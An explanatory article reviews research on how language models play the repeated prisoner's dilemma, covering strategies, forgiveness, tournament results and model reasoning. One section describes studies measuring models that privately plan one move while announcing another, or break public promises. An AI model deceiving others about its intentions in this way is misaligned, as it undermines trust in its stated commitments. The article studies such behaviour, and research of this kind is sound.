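# How language models play repeated games: strategy, forgiveness and deception

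## What are repeated games, forgiveness and deception?

A repeated game is one that the same players play for several rounds, so that each can react to earlier rounds. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Repetition gives players an added reason to behave well, because a partner who lost out in one round can respond in the next. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long used repeated games to study cooperation, and in recent years researchers have run the same tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

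### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this work uses one game. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners that gave it its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, neither knowing what the other will choose. With the usual payoffs, they score as follows:

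| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Game theorists label these payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets S and is said to be exploited.

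In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The player can work this out without knowing anything about the other's character or payoffs. Yet if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own.

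For repeated play, theorists usually also require that 2R exceed T + S. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so two players do better by cooperating in every round than by taking turns exploiting each other.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose that after each round the game continues with a fixed probability d and otherwise ends. Suppose also that the partner plays grim trigger, which means they cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever.

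A player who always cooperates with this partner earns 3 in every round that takes place. The expected total is 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − d). A player who defects now earns 5 at once, and after that can do no better than mutual defection at 1 point a round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least one half. The general condition is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not change this condition, because a player faces the same choice in every round as long as both have cooperated so far.

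With a stopping probability of 10%, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14, but at 60% cooperating is worth 5 points and defecting about 5.7. Researchers can therefore make cooperation more or less rewarding by changing the stopping probability. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. At 50%, a player facing grim trigger does equally well by cooperating or defecting.

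The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone. The folk theorem shows that if future rounds matter enough, there is an equilibrium with any given share of mutual cooperation, from none of the rounds to all of them. We can therefore use theory to check whether a player's strategy is an equilibrium, but we need an experiment to find out which of the many equilibria a player will aim for.

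### A known last round

The argument for cooperation depends on the chance of another round. If both players know the game lasts exactly ten rounds, neither can be punished or rewarded after round ten, so both defect in that round, as they would in a single game. In round nine, both can foresee this and know that nothing they do will change it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so they defect from round one.

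Defecting in round ten earns more points whatever a player believes about the other, but defecting in round one makes sense only for a player who is sure that the other is rational, is sure that the other thinks the same of them, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a slight chance of meeting a partner who does not always defect can make frequent cooperation the better policy. Strangely, the argument for defecting from the start also requires each player to expect defection in the next round after a long run of mutual cooperation. People play long games of fixed length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds.

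A player in a ten-round game can cooperate in the early rounds without making a mistake, but gives up points by cooperating in the tenth. Researchers who want to avoid this end effect hide the number of rounds or give the game a set chance of ending after each round.

### Axelrod's tournaments and the named strategies

Much of the vocabulary for strategies comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move.

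Axelrod then ran a second tournament with 63 programs. He gave the entrants the results of the first, but this time he did not tell them how long the matches would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited it with five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it can return to cooperation, it is not designed to outscore its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code of the 63 entries and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat had the best average score and won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate relative, written by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%, so Axelrod might have announced another winner with different luck. When the team added newer strategies, they found that the original field had been especially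 favourable to tit-for-tat. In a tournament of the 2000s that closely followed Axelrod's rules, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

No strategy is best against every set of opponents. Constant defection scores highest against opponents who ignore earlier moves, but it does worse than constant cooperation against opponents who all play grim trigger. A strategy's tournament result therefore depends partly on which other strategies entered, including when the entrants are language models.

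The best-known strategies are memory-one strategies, which set the chance of cooperating based only on the outcome of the previous round. Four probabilities and an opening move describe such a strategy completely. Every strategy below opens by cooperating, except always defect.

| Strategy | Chance of cooperating after both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After both defected |
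|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | a small chance | 1 | the same small chance |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after scoring 5 or 3 and changes it after scoring 1 or 0. Forgiver, which some authors call "Firm but Fair", defects only in the round after it is exploited.

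### Accidents and forgiveness

Axelrod called tit-for-tat forgiving because it cooperates again with a partner who has defected, once that partner returns to cooperating. In a stricter sense, a player forgives only if it cooperates in the round right after it cooperated and its partner defected. Tit-for-tat never forgives in this sense. Neither does the strategy called Forgiver, whose name fits only its willingness to cooperate again after both players have defected.

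The difference lowers players' scores once there is noise, meaning that players make moves by accident or misread each other's moves. For example, two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Ben, have cooperated for four rounds. In round five, Ann defects by accident.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Points (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 5 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5, 0 |
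| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 7 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 8 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

Each player now copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another accident could restore cooperation, but it could just as easily lead both to defect. In a long game with any steady error rate below one half, two tit-for-tat players each average 2.25 points a round, the mean of the four payoffs and the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

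After the same accident, what happens next depends on the pair's strategies. Two grim-trigger players defect from then on and get 1 point a round. Two Forgivers alternate just as Ann and Ben do. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in round six, both get a low payoff, and are cooperating again by round seven. The drawback of win-stay, lose-shift is that it also cooperates in every other round with a partner who always defects.

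Generous tit-for-tat repairs the damage by forgiving at random. If Ben sometimes cooperates after being exploited, the alternation soon stops. But if he forgives too often, Ann has a reason to defect on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a formula that Per Molander worked out in 1985 for how often to forgive:

g = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

Each term closes off one way of taking advantage. Consider a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round the partner meets retaliation with probability 1 − g and then loses R − S, or 3 points. The defection does not pay as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most one third. Now consider a partner who defects in every round. That partner gets 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise, an average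 of 1 + 4g, which stays at or below the 3 points of steady cooperation as long as g is at most one half. The smaller limit decides the matter, so with these payoffs a player should forgive one time in three. (The encyclopedia's text gives 25% for the same payoffs, but the formula it prints yields one third.)

The figure assumes that accidents are rare, that the game is long enough for a punishment one round later to count almost in full, and that the player may face partners who would exploit leniency. If both players were sure to be generous, more forgiveness would be better. When accidents are so frequent that a partner's moves are nearly random, neither kindness nor punishment can influence them, and constant defection scores best. With moderate noise, some leniency still helped in at least one tournament, where every move had a 10% chance of being altered. Tit-for-tat finished sixth of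 21, behind a strategy that defects only after its partner defects twice in a row.

When a player's rule is unknown, as with a language model, researchers measure forgiveness by counting its moves. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines forgivingness as the share of the opponent's defections that the player answers with cooperation in the next round. If the opponent defects twenty times and the player cooperates right after five of those defections, the rate is 25%. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger score 0%, and always cooperate scores 100%, so a high rate is not a sign of good play.

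The rate counts every defection by the opponent, including those in rounds where both players defected. Forgiver, facing a partner who always defects, cooperates in every second round, so it scores about 50% even though it never cooperates right after being exploited. The measure in *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) also includes the times when a player keeps defecting after the opponent has returned to cooperation, so its scores are not comparable with those of Singh and colleagues.

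### Deception, and exploitation without words

Some experiments let players announce what they will do before they move. These announcements are non-binding and don't change the payoffs, so in a single round defection remains the better move whatever anyone has promised. In a repeated game, if a player breaks an announcement, the others may not believe the next one.

Deception here means announcing an action other than the one the player intends to take. To detect it, an experimenter needs some evidence of the intention as well as the message and the move. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each round into three stages. Each model first writes a private plan stating the action it intends and the announcement it will make. It then makes its announcement to the group, and finally chooses an action after seeing all the announcements.

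Comparing the stages separates deception, where the announcement differs from the private plan, from a broken announcement, where the action differs from the announcement. A player who plans and announces cooperation but defects after reading the others' announcements has broken its announcement without deceiving. If a player plans to defect, announces cooperation and then changes its mind and cooperates, it has deceived but kept its announcement. Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated when the player also deceived and its action followed the plan. They measure stated intentions, and caution that the private plan is itself text the model generated and may not reflect the computation that produced the move.

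*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), an earlier study of single-round games, leaves out the plan and uses announcements assigned by the experimenters. It can therefore show how readily a model breaks a public promise, but not whether a model would choose to make a false one.

A player can also exploit a partner without saying anything. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 points instead of 30 and leaves the partner with 27. The earlier cooperation may have served only to win trust, but the player announced nothing and so did not deceive in the sense above. An observer cannot tell the player's intent from the moves alone, because a player who planned the betrayal from the start makes the same moves as one who noticed only in round ten that no punishment could follow.

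### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. To have it play a game, the experimenter writes a prompt that gives the rules, the payoffs and the history of play, then asks for a move. A program reads the reply, works out the score and writes the next prompt. Every prompt must include the history because the model does not otherwise retain earlier rounds. The model receives nothing for the points it scores, so its play depends partly on the goal stated in the prompt.

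Pal and colleagues deliberately avoid the game's usual terms. They call the two moves L and R, describe the payoffs in plain sentences, state that the final reward is the total number of points, and ask for a single letter with no explanation. Singh and colleagues instead name the prisoner's dilemma in their prompt, ask the model to "cooperate" or "defect", and supply the earlier rounds as chat messages. Models learn from text that includes decades of writing about this game, so the familiar words might lead them to give a textbook answer.

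Researchers have two main ways to find out what strategy a model follows. One is to have it play whole games against another model, a person or a fixed program such as tit-for-tat, and study the record. Singh and colleagues did this with 240 classical strategies as opponents, in games that either lasted a known 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The other way is to ask the model for its move in each situation separately. Pal and colleagues gave each model five situations, the opening round and the four possible outcomes of a previous round, and asked for a move 50 times in each. The answers give the model's row in the table of strategies, which can be used to calculate how it would do against opponents it has never played. Prompts that show only one past round can't reveal whether a model would stop cooperating after a third betrayal, so the team also tested prompts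 with two past rounds and ran ten-round games in which the model saw the full history.

Researchers must repeat each question because a model's replies can vary between attempts. It also helps to check that the model understands the prompt. Fontana and colleagues asked their models questions during play, such as which payoff a given pair of moves would bring or what a player had done in round five. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, was poor at adding up the score from the record of past rounds, but did much better once the prompt included running totals. Against an opponent who always defected, Llama 2 kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but gradually returned to full cooperation after about round 50 when the prompt included the complete history.

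## Which strategies do models play when left to choose?

When told only how the game works and that points count, most recent models open by cooperating and keep cooperating for as long as the other player does. They differ in how they respond once somebody defects. To study these responses, Pal and colleagues asked five models for a move in every possible situation, while Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models play thousands of matches against each other and against classical strategies. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may play differently.

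### Asking for every move

We can't always identify a model's strategy from its moves. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues paired their five models in every combination, including each model with a copy of itself, and told them the game would last at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round of all 15 games. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, grim trigger and Forgiver would all have produced that record, so we can't tell from it which of them a model was playing.

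Asking for a move after each possible outcome avoids this problem. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 attempts, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Model | Opening round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After both defected | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
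| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |

Claude and GPT-4o match a named strategy exactly. GPT-5 falls between two strategies that differ only in what they do after exploiting the other player, and it split its answers almost evenly in that situation. Gemini and Llama fit their labels less closely. Gemini is labelled win-stay, lose-shift, but it sometimes opened by defecting, which that strategy never does. Llama is labelled generous tit-for-tat, which responds the same way to mutual defection and to being exploited, but Llama cooperated far more often after mutual defection. The team set the models to vary their answers as little as possible,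 so 50 identical answers show only that a model is consistent under one wording and can't be treated as the choices of 50 separate players.

All the models except Llama cooperated because the game was repeated. When the prompt described a single round and no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 attempts, and Gemini defected in 42. Llama cooperated all 50 times.

We can also use a model's whole row to check whether its strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that no other strategy earns more against the model than a copy of the model would. For a memory-one strategy, we only need to test the 32 opponents whose choice in each of the five situations is fixed. If the game never ends, all five models pass this test and cooperate fully with copies of themselves. If the game has just a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o and Llama pass.

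Claude's strategy, Forgiver, cooperates in every second round with a player who always defects. The defector therefore scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3 points a round, the same as steady cooperation. But if the game might stop after any round, earlier rounds are more likely to be played than later ones, and the defector scores the 5 first. If d is the chance of another round, the defector's average is (5 + d)/(1 + d), which is more than 3 whenever d is less than 1. With a 1% chance of stopping, the average is 3.01, so defecting earns barely more than cooperating. With a 50% chance, it is 3.67, which makes this a serious fault in Forgiver.

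### Changing the game's length and payoffs

A sensible player should become less tolerant as the game becomes more likely to end. Pal and colleagues tested whether the models do this by adding a sentence to the prompt with one of four stopping probabilities, from 1% to 50%.

Claude played Forgiver at all four stopping probabilities. Llama played grim trigger at all four, apart from two answers, although it had sometimes forgiven when the prompt didn't state a probability. GPT-5 cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, as expected. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated 43 times out of 50 when the stopping probability was 1%, but only 9 times when it was 50%. After mutual defection, the count fell from 50 to 32. Gemini cooperated less in the opening round, 49 times at 1% and fewer than half the time at 50%, though two tables in the paper's supplement give different counts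 for 50%, 10 in one and 23 in the other. GPT-4o moved back and forth between grim trigger and something closer to win-stay, lose-shift, and the same tables also give different counts for it.

GPT-5 and Gemini, which did adjust in the right direction, never reached an equilibrium, though they missed by very different amounts. Llama's grim trigger was an equilibrium at every stopping probability, and GPT-4o's strategy was one at every stopping probability except 50%. The team drew a million memory-one opponents at random and measured the share that earned more against each model than a copy of that model did. For Gemini, the share never rose above about 5%, but for GPT-5 it grew from 1.5% at the lowest stopping probability to 74% at the highest.

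A second test changed the payoffs. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10, and mutual defection earned each player x. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 + x and the other earned 0. A player therefore gains exactly x by defecting, whatever the other player does. Against grim trigger, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least x/10, so a higher x makes cooperation harder to sustain. At x = 10, two defectors earn as much as two cooperators, so mutual cooperation has no advantage.

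GPT-5 again became harsher as x rose, though not at every step. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated 50 times when x was 0, 25 times when x was 3 and 11 times when x was 9. Gemini cooperated in the opening round 50 times when x was 0 and 5 times when x was 9. GPT-4o played roughly win-stay, lose-shift at the two lowest values of x and grim trigger above them. Claude played Forgiver throughout the range from 0 to 9. Forgiver is a poor rule at the top of that range, because a constant defector averages 5 + x points against it, which is more than the 10 points from steady cooperation once x is above 5.

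Llama's answers were erratic. After being exploited, it cooperated 50 times at x = 0, 5 times at x = 5, and 47 times at x = 10, where forgiving could bring no benefit. Claude and GPT-4o also opened by cooperating in all 50 attempts at x = 10, so the models that looked most cooperative in the ordinary game did not always consider what cooperation would earn.

### Showing the model one more round

When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds in the prompt instead of one, the number of situations rose from five to 21, and some of the strategies changed.

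Claude no longer played Forgiver. If it had been exploited two rounds earlier, it defected in all 50 attempts even when both players had cooperated since. It also waited longer before offering cooperation to a player who kept defecting. Llama changed the other way and forgave nearly always, unless it had been exploited twice in a row. The counts imply the following long-run scores for a player who defects in every round:

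| Model | Defector's points per round, model sees one past round | Defector's points per round, model sees two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.72 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

When Claude can see the last two rounds, it cooperates with a constant defector in one round out of three, so the defector earns 5, 1 and 1 points. Llama cooperates in two rounds out of three, so the defector earns 5, 5 and 1, more than it would earn by cooperating. This fits the team's finding that, in very long games, the two-round strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are equilibria and Llama's is not. Gemini's strategy is not an equilibrium either. Constant defection earns only 1 point a round against it, so some other pattern of play must exploit it.

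The names in the first table therefore describe how a model answers when it sees one past round. The same model may play differently in a longer game when it sees the full history.

### The last round

Pal and colleagues also repeated their ten-round games, changing only the prompt, which now said that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Four of the five models still cooperated in every round. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game. This earned it two extra points against each of the other models, but when it played itself, both copies scored two points fewer.

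No model defected earlier, so none followed backward induction to its conclusion, but only cooperating in round ten was a clear mistake. Oddly, Claude and GPT-4o made it, although both had always defected when the prompt described a single round. The last round presents the same decision, with the same payoffs and no future rounds, yet they treated it as another round of a cooperative game.

GPT-5 may have done better because it could think more before answering. The team set its reasoning effort to high, which means that it works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. They did not try lower settings, so this is a guess. They also ran only one game per pair.

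### A tournament with five entrants

Pal and colleagues then used the models' rows to calculate how they would score against each other. They held 15 tournaments, one for each version of the game: the original, the four stopping probabilities, nine of the payoff settings, and one in which the prompt told the models to play "like a pro". According to the main text, Claude won 12 of the tournaments and came in the top three in the rest. The team concluded that Forgiver succeeds among language models.

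The paper's supplement does not support this. In its tables, Claude comes first or joint first in seven tournaments, fourth in two and last in two. Gemini and GPT-4o each win three outright. The supplement also gives total points for each group of tournaments. Gemini has the highest total across the four stopping probabilities, where Claude is last, and across the eleven payoff settings, where Claude is fourth.

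Many of the margins are tiny. In the original game, where a perfect score was 15, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792. The scores were so close because four of the five models always opened by cooperating and always continued after mutual cooperation, so they scored 3 points a round against each other regardless of how they would have responded to a defection. Only Gemini sometimes defected first. The ranking mostly reflects how well each model handled Gemini's opening move. In the one tournament where Gemini always opened by cooperating, all five tied.

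Gemini's caution helped it when defection earned more points. At x = 9, it scored 56.3 points and Claude scored 44.8. We can't learn much about which strategy is best in general from a field of five strategies with no constant defector and no noise, especially since two Forgivers handle accidents badly.

### Matches against classical strategies

In July 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros reported seven tournaments in which models faced a larger and tougher field and made 31,949 decisions. Most tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of ten classical strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model. The strategies included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, random play and a "Bayesian" program, which estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves and chooses the best reply.

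Each tournament had five phases. In a phase, every player met every other player once, for up to 30 rounds, and after each round the match ended with a fixed probability of 10%, 25% or 75%. Strategies that scored above average could gain copies for the next phase, and weak ones lost copies. The prompt contained the payoffs, the stopping probability, up to 20 past moves and an instruction to maximise the model's total score. The model had to write a short reason before choosing C or D.

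The table gives results for the six tournaments of this kind. "Basic" means Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "advanced" means Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Ranks compare the 12 strategies by points per move.

| Tournament | Google: points per move (rank) | Google: cooperation | OpenAI: points per move (rank) | OpenAI: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 10% stopping probability | 2.54 (8th) | 63% | 2.67 (7th) | 81% |
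| Basic, 25% | 2.56 (9th) | 47% | 2.57 (7th) | 80% |
| Advanced, 10% | 2.79 (7th) | 85% | 2.80 (6th) | 88% |
| Advanced, 25% | 2.72 (4th) | 77% | 2.66 (8th) | 87% |
| Advanced, 75% | 2.21 (4th) | 2% | 2.17 (7th) | 96% |
| Advanced, 10%, with a random player added back each phase | 2.83 (7th) | 84% | 2.75 (8th) | 87% |

The models differed most when each round had a 75% chance of ending the match. Matches then last 1.33 rounds on average, and the chance of another round is 25%, far below the 50% at which cooperating with grim trigger becomes worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and grew from two copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated almost every time and had no copies left by the third phase. Their average scores look close only because Gemini's average also includes the later phases, when nearly all its opponents were defectors.

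Payne and Alloui-Cros call the models highly competitive because they almost never died out, but survival was easy in most of these tournaments. Each strategy's number of copies was rounded to a whole number, so a strategy with two copies usually kept both unless its score was at least 12% above the average or 13% below it. In one tournament at 25%, no strategy gained or lost a copy in five phases, and even the random player survived. Scores are a better guide, and by score the models mostly finished in the middle of the table. Each tournament ran only once, so small differences could easily be luck.

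A seventh tournament began with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, along with the Bayesian program and the random player. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

The table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. Its last three rows come from the seventh tournament.

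| Model and stopping probability | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 10%, mostly against models | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
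| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10%, mostly against models | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 10%, mostly against models | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |

All three models almost never broke off mutual cooperation. After a defection, Gemini rarely cooperated again, GPT-4o mini did so more often, and Claude 3 Haiku did so most often. When the stopping probability rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini became less willing to cooperate after either player had exploited the other. GPT-4o mini became more willing, though in theory it should have become less willing.

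### What the written reasons show

The models' written reasons help to explain this difference. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models check whether each of about 3,200 reasons mentioned how long the match might last and whether it considered the opponent's strategy. Across all the tournaments, basic and advanced, Google's models mentioned the length of the match in about 95% of their reasons and OpenAI's models in about 76%. Both companies' models discussed the opponent in roughly three-quarters of their reasons.

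When the game had a 75% chance of ending, Gemini's stated reasons nearly always included the likely end, and it then defected. GPT-4o mini could cite the same probability and still cooperate. In one example, its stated reason was that cooperating might build trust if the game went on.

The two models that read the reasons sometimes disagreed. The paper reports their agreement, corrected for chance, as 0.79 in its text (1 is perfect), but as 0.75 for the length of the match and 0.60 for the opponent in its table. One model counted any reaction to the opponent's last move as thinking about the opponent, while the other required a guess about the opponent's strategy. The figures for the length of the match are therefore more reliable.

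### Are the models reasoning or remembering?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their tournaments did more than recall what others have written about this game, and that the models' written reasoning led to their moves. Recall alone could still be enough for a model to play well.

They point out that the models faced situations no text describes, with random opponents, uncertain endings and other language models to play against. But a player who remembers a simple rule can apply it in a new match. Tit-for-tat requires only the opponent's last move, and defecting when the game is nearly certain to end is standard textbook advice. Some of the reasons the models gave plainly drew on this literature. In one, Gemini named tit-for-tat and praised it as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", much as Axelrod had.

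Differences in how the models play don't rule out that they were only remembering. The paper also argues that models relying only on memory should all play alike, because they have presumably read the same literature. But that literature recommends several strategies, and companies train their models differently, so two models might recall different advice. The contrast at 75% shows that Gemini used the stopping probability and GPT-4o mini mostly didn't, but not how Gemini arrived at its decision.

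Just after an opponent defected, OpenAI models retaliated 76% of the time when their stated reasons discussed the opponent, and never when the reasons did not. The reasons may not have caused the moves, because the same history could have produced both. A run of defections gives a model something to write about and also makes it more likely to defect.

The models' mistakes are more persuasive evidence that the reasons they write shape their moves. In one match with a 75% stopping probability, Gemini cooperated after writing that it expected four rounds, when the right figure was 1.33. In another, an OpenAI model cooperated after writing that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had defected in the previous round. Both moves fit the false statement rather than the facts. However, these are a few examples out of nearly 32,000, and a model already inclined to cooperate might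 also write something false that supports cooperating. To settle the matter, researchers would need to edit the reasons and see whether the moves change.

Pal and colleagues required models to answer with one letter and no explanation. The models still produced recognisable strategies, so a model does not need to write out its reasoning to play one. Claude played Forgiver whatever the payoffs, which looks like a fixed rule, but GPT-5 responded gradually to the same payoffs, which is harder to explain as the memory of a single strategy. On the evidence so far, some models take account of a particular game's payoffs, and their written reasons probably affect some of their moves. Neither study rules out that the models are applying general rules learned from text.

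### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree fairly well about Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro never cooperated after being exploited, and Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom did. They disagree about Anthropic's models. Claude 3 Haiku, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as the most forgiving of the three models, cooperated after being exploited 63% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did in 50 attempts. The gap is smaller for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o mini cooperated after being exploited 16% to 47% of the time, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 never did.

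The most obvious explanation is that these are different models. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and was already old when it was tested, and it appeared in only one tournament. The conditions differed as well:

| | Pal and colleagues | Payne and Alloui-Cros |
|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | One or two rounds in most tests | Up to 20 rounds |
| Answer | One letter, no explanation | A written reason, then a letter |
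| Randomness of replies | As low as possible | Moderate |
| Names of the moves | L and R | C and D |
| What the figures measure | Answers to a stated situation | Average behaviour in matches |

Neither team changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The last one could change how forgiving a model appears even if its strategy stays the same. For example, a model that forgives a single defection after a long friendly spell, but never forgives a player who defects constantly, will have a high average forgiveness among friendly opponents and a low one among hostile opponents.

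Something like this may have happened with GPT-4o mini. With the same stopping probability of 10%, it cooperated after being exploited 15.5% of the time among classical strategies, 23.4% when a random player was repeatedly added, and 47.3% among other language models. Pal and colleagues make a related criticism in their supplement, arguing that the averages describe behaviour over whole histories, not the rule a model follows after a given outcome.

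Their own method has the opposite weakness. A model in ordinary use would normally see the whole history, and even one extra round of history changed the strategies of Claude and Llama. A more recent paper, *The Memory Curse* (2026), varies how many past rounds its prompt shows a model and states a 99% chance of another round. According to its subtitle, recalling more of the history weakens models' intent to cooperate.

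### Evidence from other models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several developers and generations. It also suggests that developers' models differ more in how far they cooperate than in how well they compete. Its prompt for the prisoner's dilemma announces ten rounds, so differences in cooperation there may partly reflect how models treat a known last round.

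*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) studies five families of openly available models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in 100-round games. It calls the moves blue and yellow to hide which game it is. But the prompt also describes the model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so the study tests how well models imitate people and provides little evidence of how they play by default.

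The widest comparison is in an informal forum post, *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, for which more than 100 models played each other in about 10,000 games. It reports that smaller models defect more than larger ones in the same series. That agrees with the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, where the advanced models cooperated more than the basic ones at stopping probabilities of 10% and 25%. However, there were only about two games for each pair of models, too few to say much about any one pair. The post also discusses results as wins and draws, and a high rank on that basis doesn't necessarily mean a model played well. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate throughout only draw, and a player can win by defecting but end up with fewer points than cooperation would have brought.

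## Can a model play a strategy it is told or shown?

Models can usually describe a well-known strategy and write it down as a full plan for a game. They are less reliable when they have to apply a strategy in every round, and they do badly when it requires random choices. A model might explain tit-for-tat correctly and still make the wrong move in round twelve, or imitate a strategy from sample games without being able to name it. No published study appears to have taught language models a list of named strategies, including forgiving and deceptive ones, and compared how accurately they play each, so the evidence comes from separate experiments that each test one or two of these abilities.

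### Writing a strategy in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three kinds of prompt for each. The "default" prompt described the game. The "refine" prompt also had the model criticise its draft and rewrite it. The "prose" prompt first described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, then asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. The team collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, strategy type and prompt, or 450 in all. GPT-4o turned all of them, including Claude's, into Python programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

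The models made no choices during the matches, so the experiment tests how well they write strategies, not how well they follow them. It also doesn't measure how often they write faulty programs, because the team repaired those where the model's intention was clear and replaced the rest.

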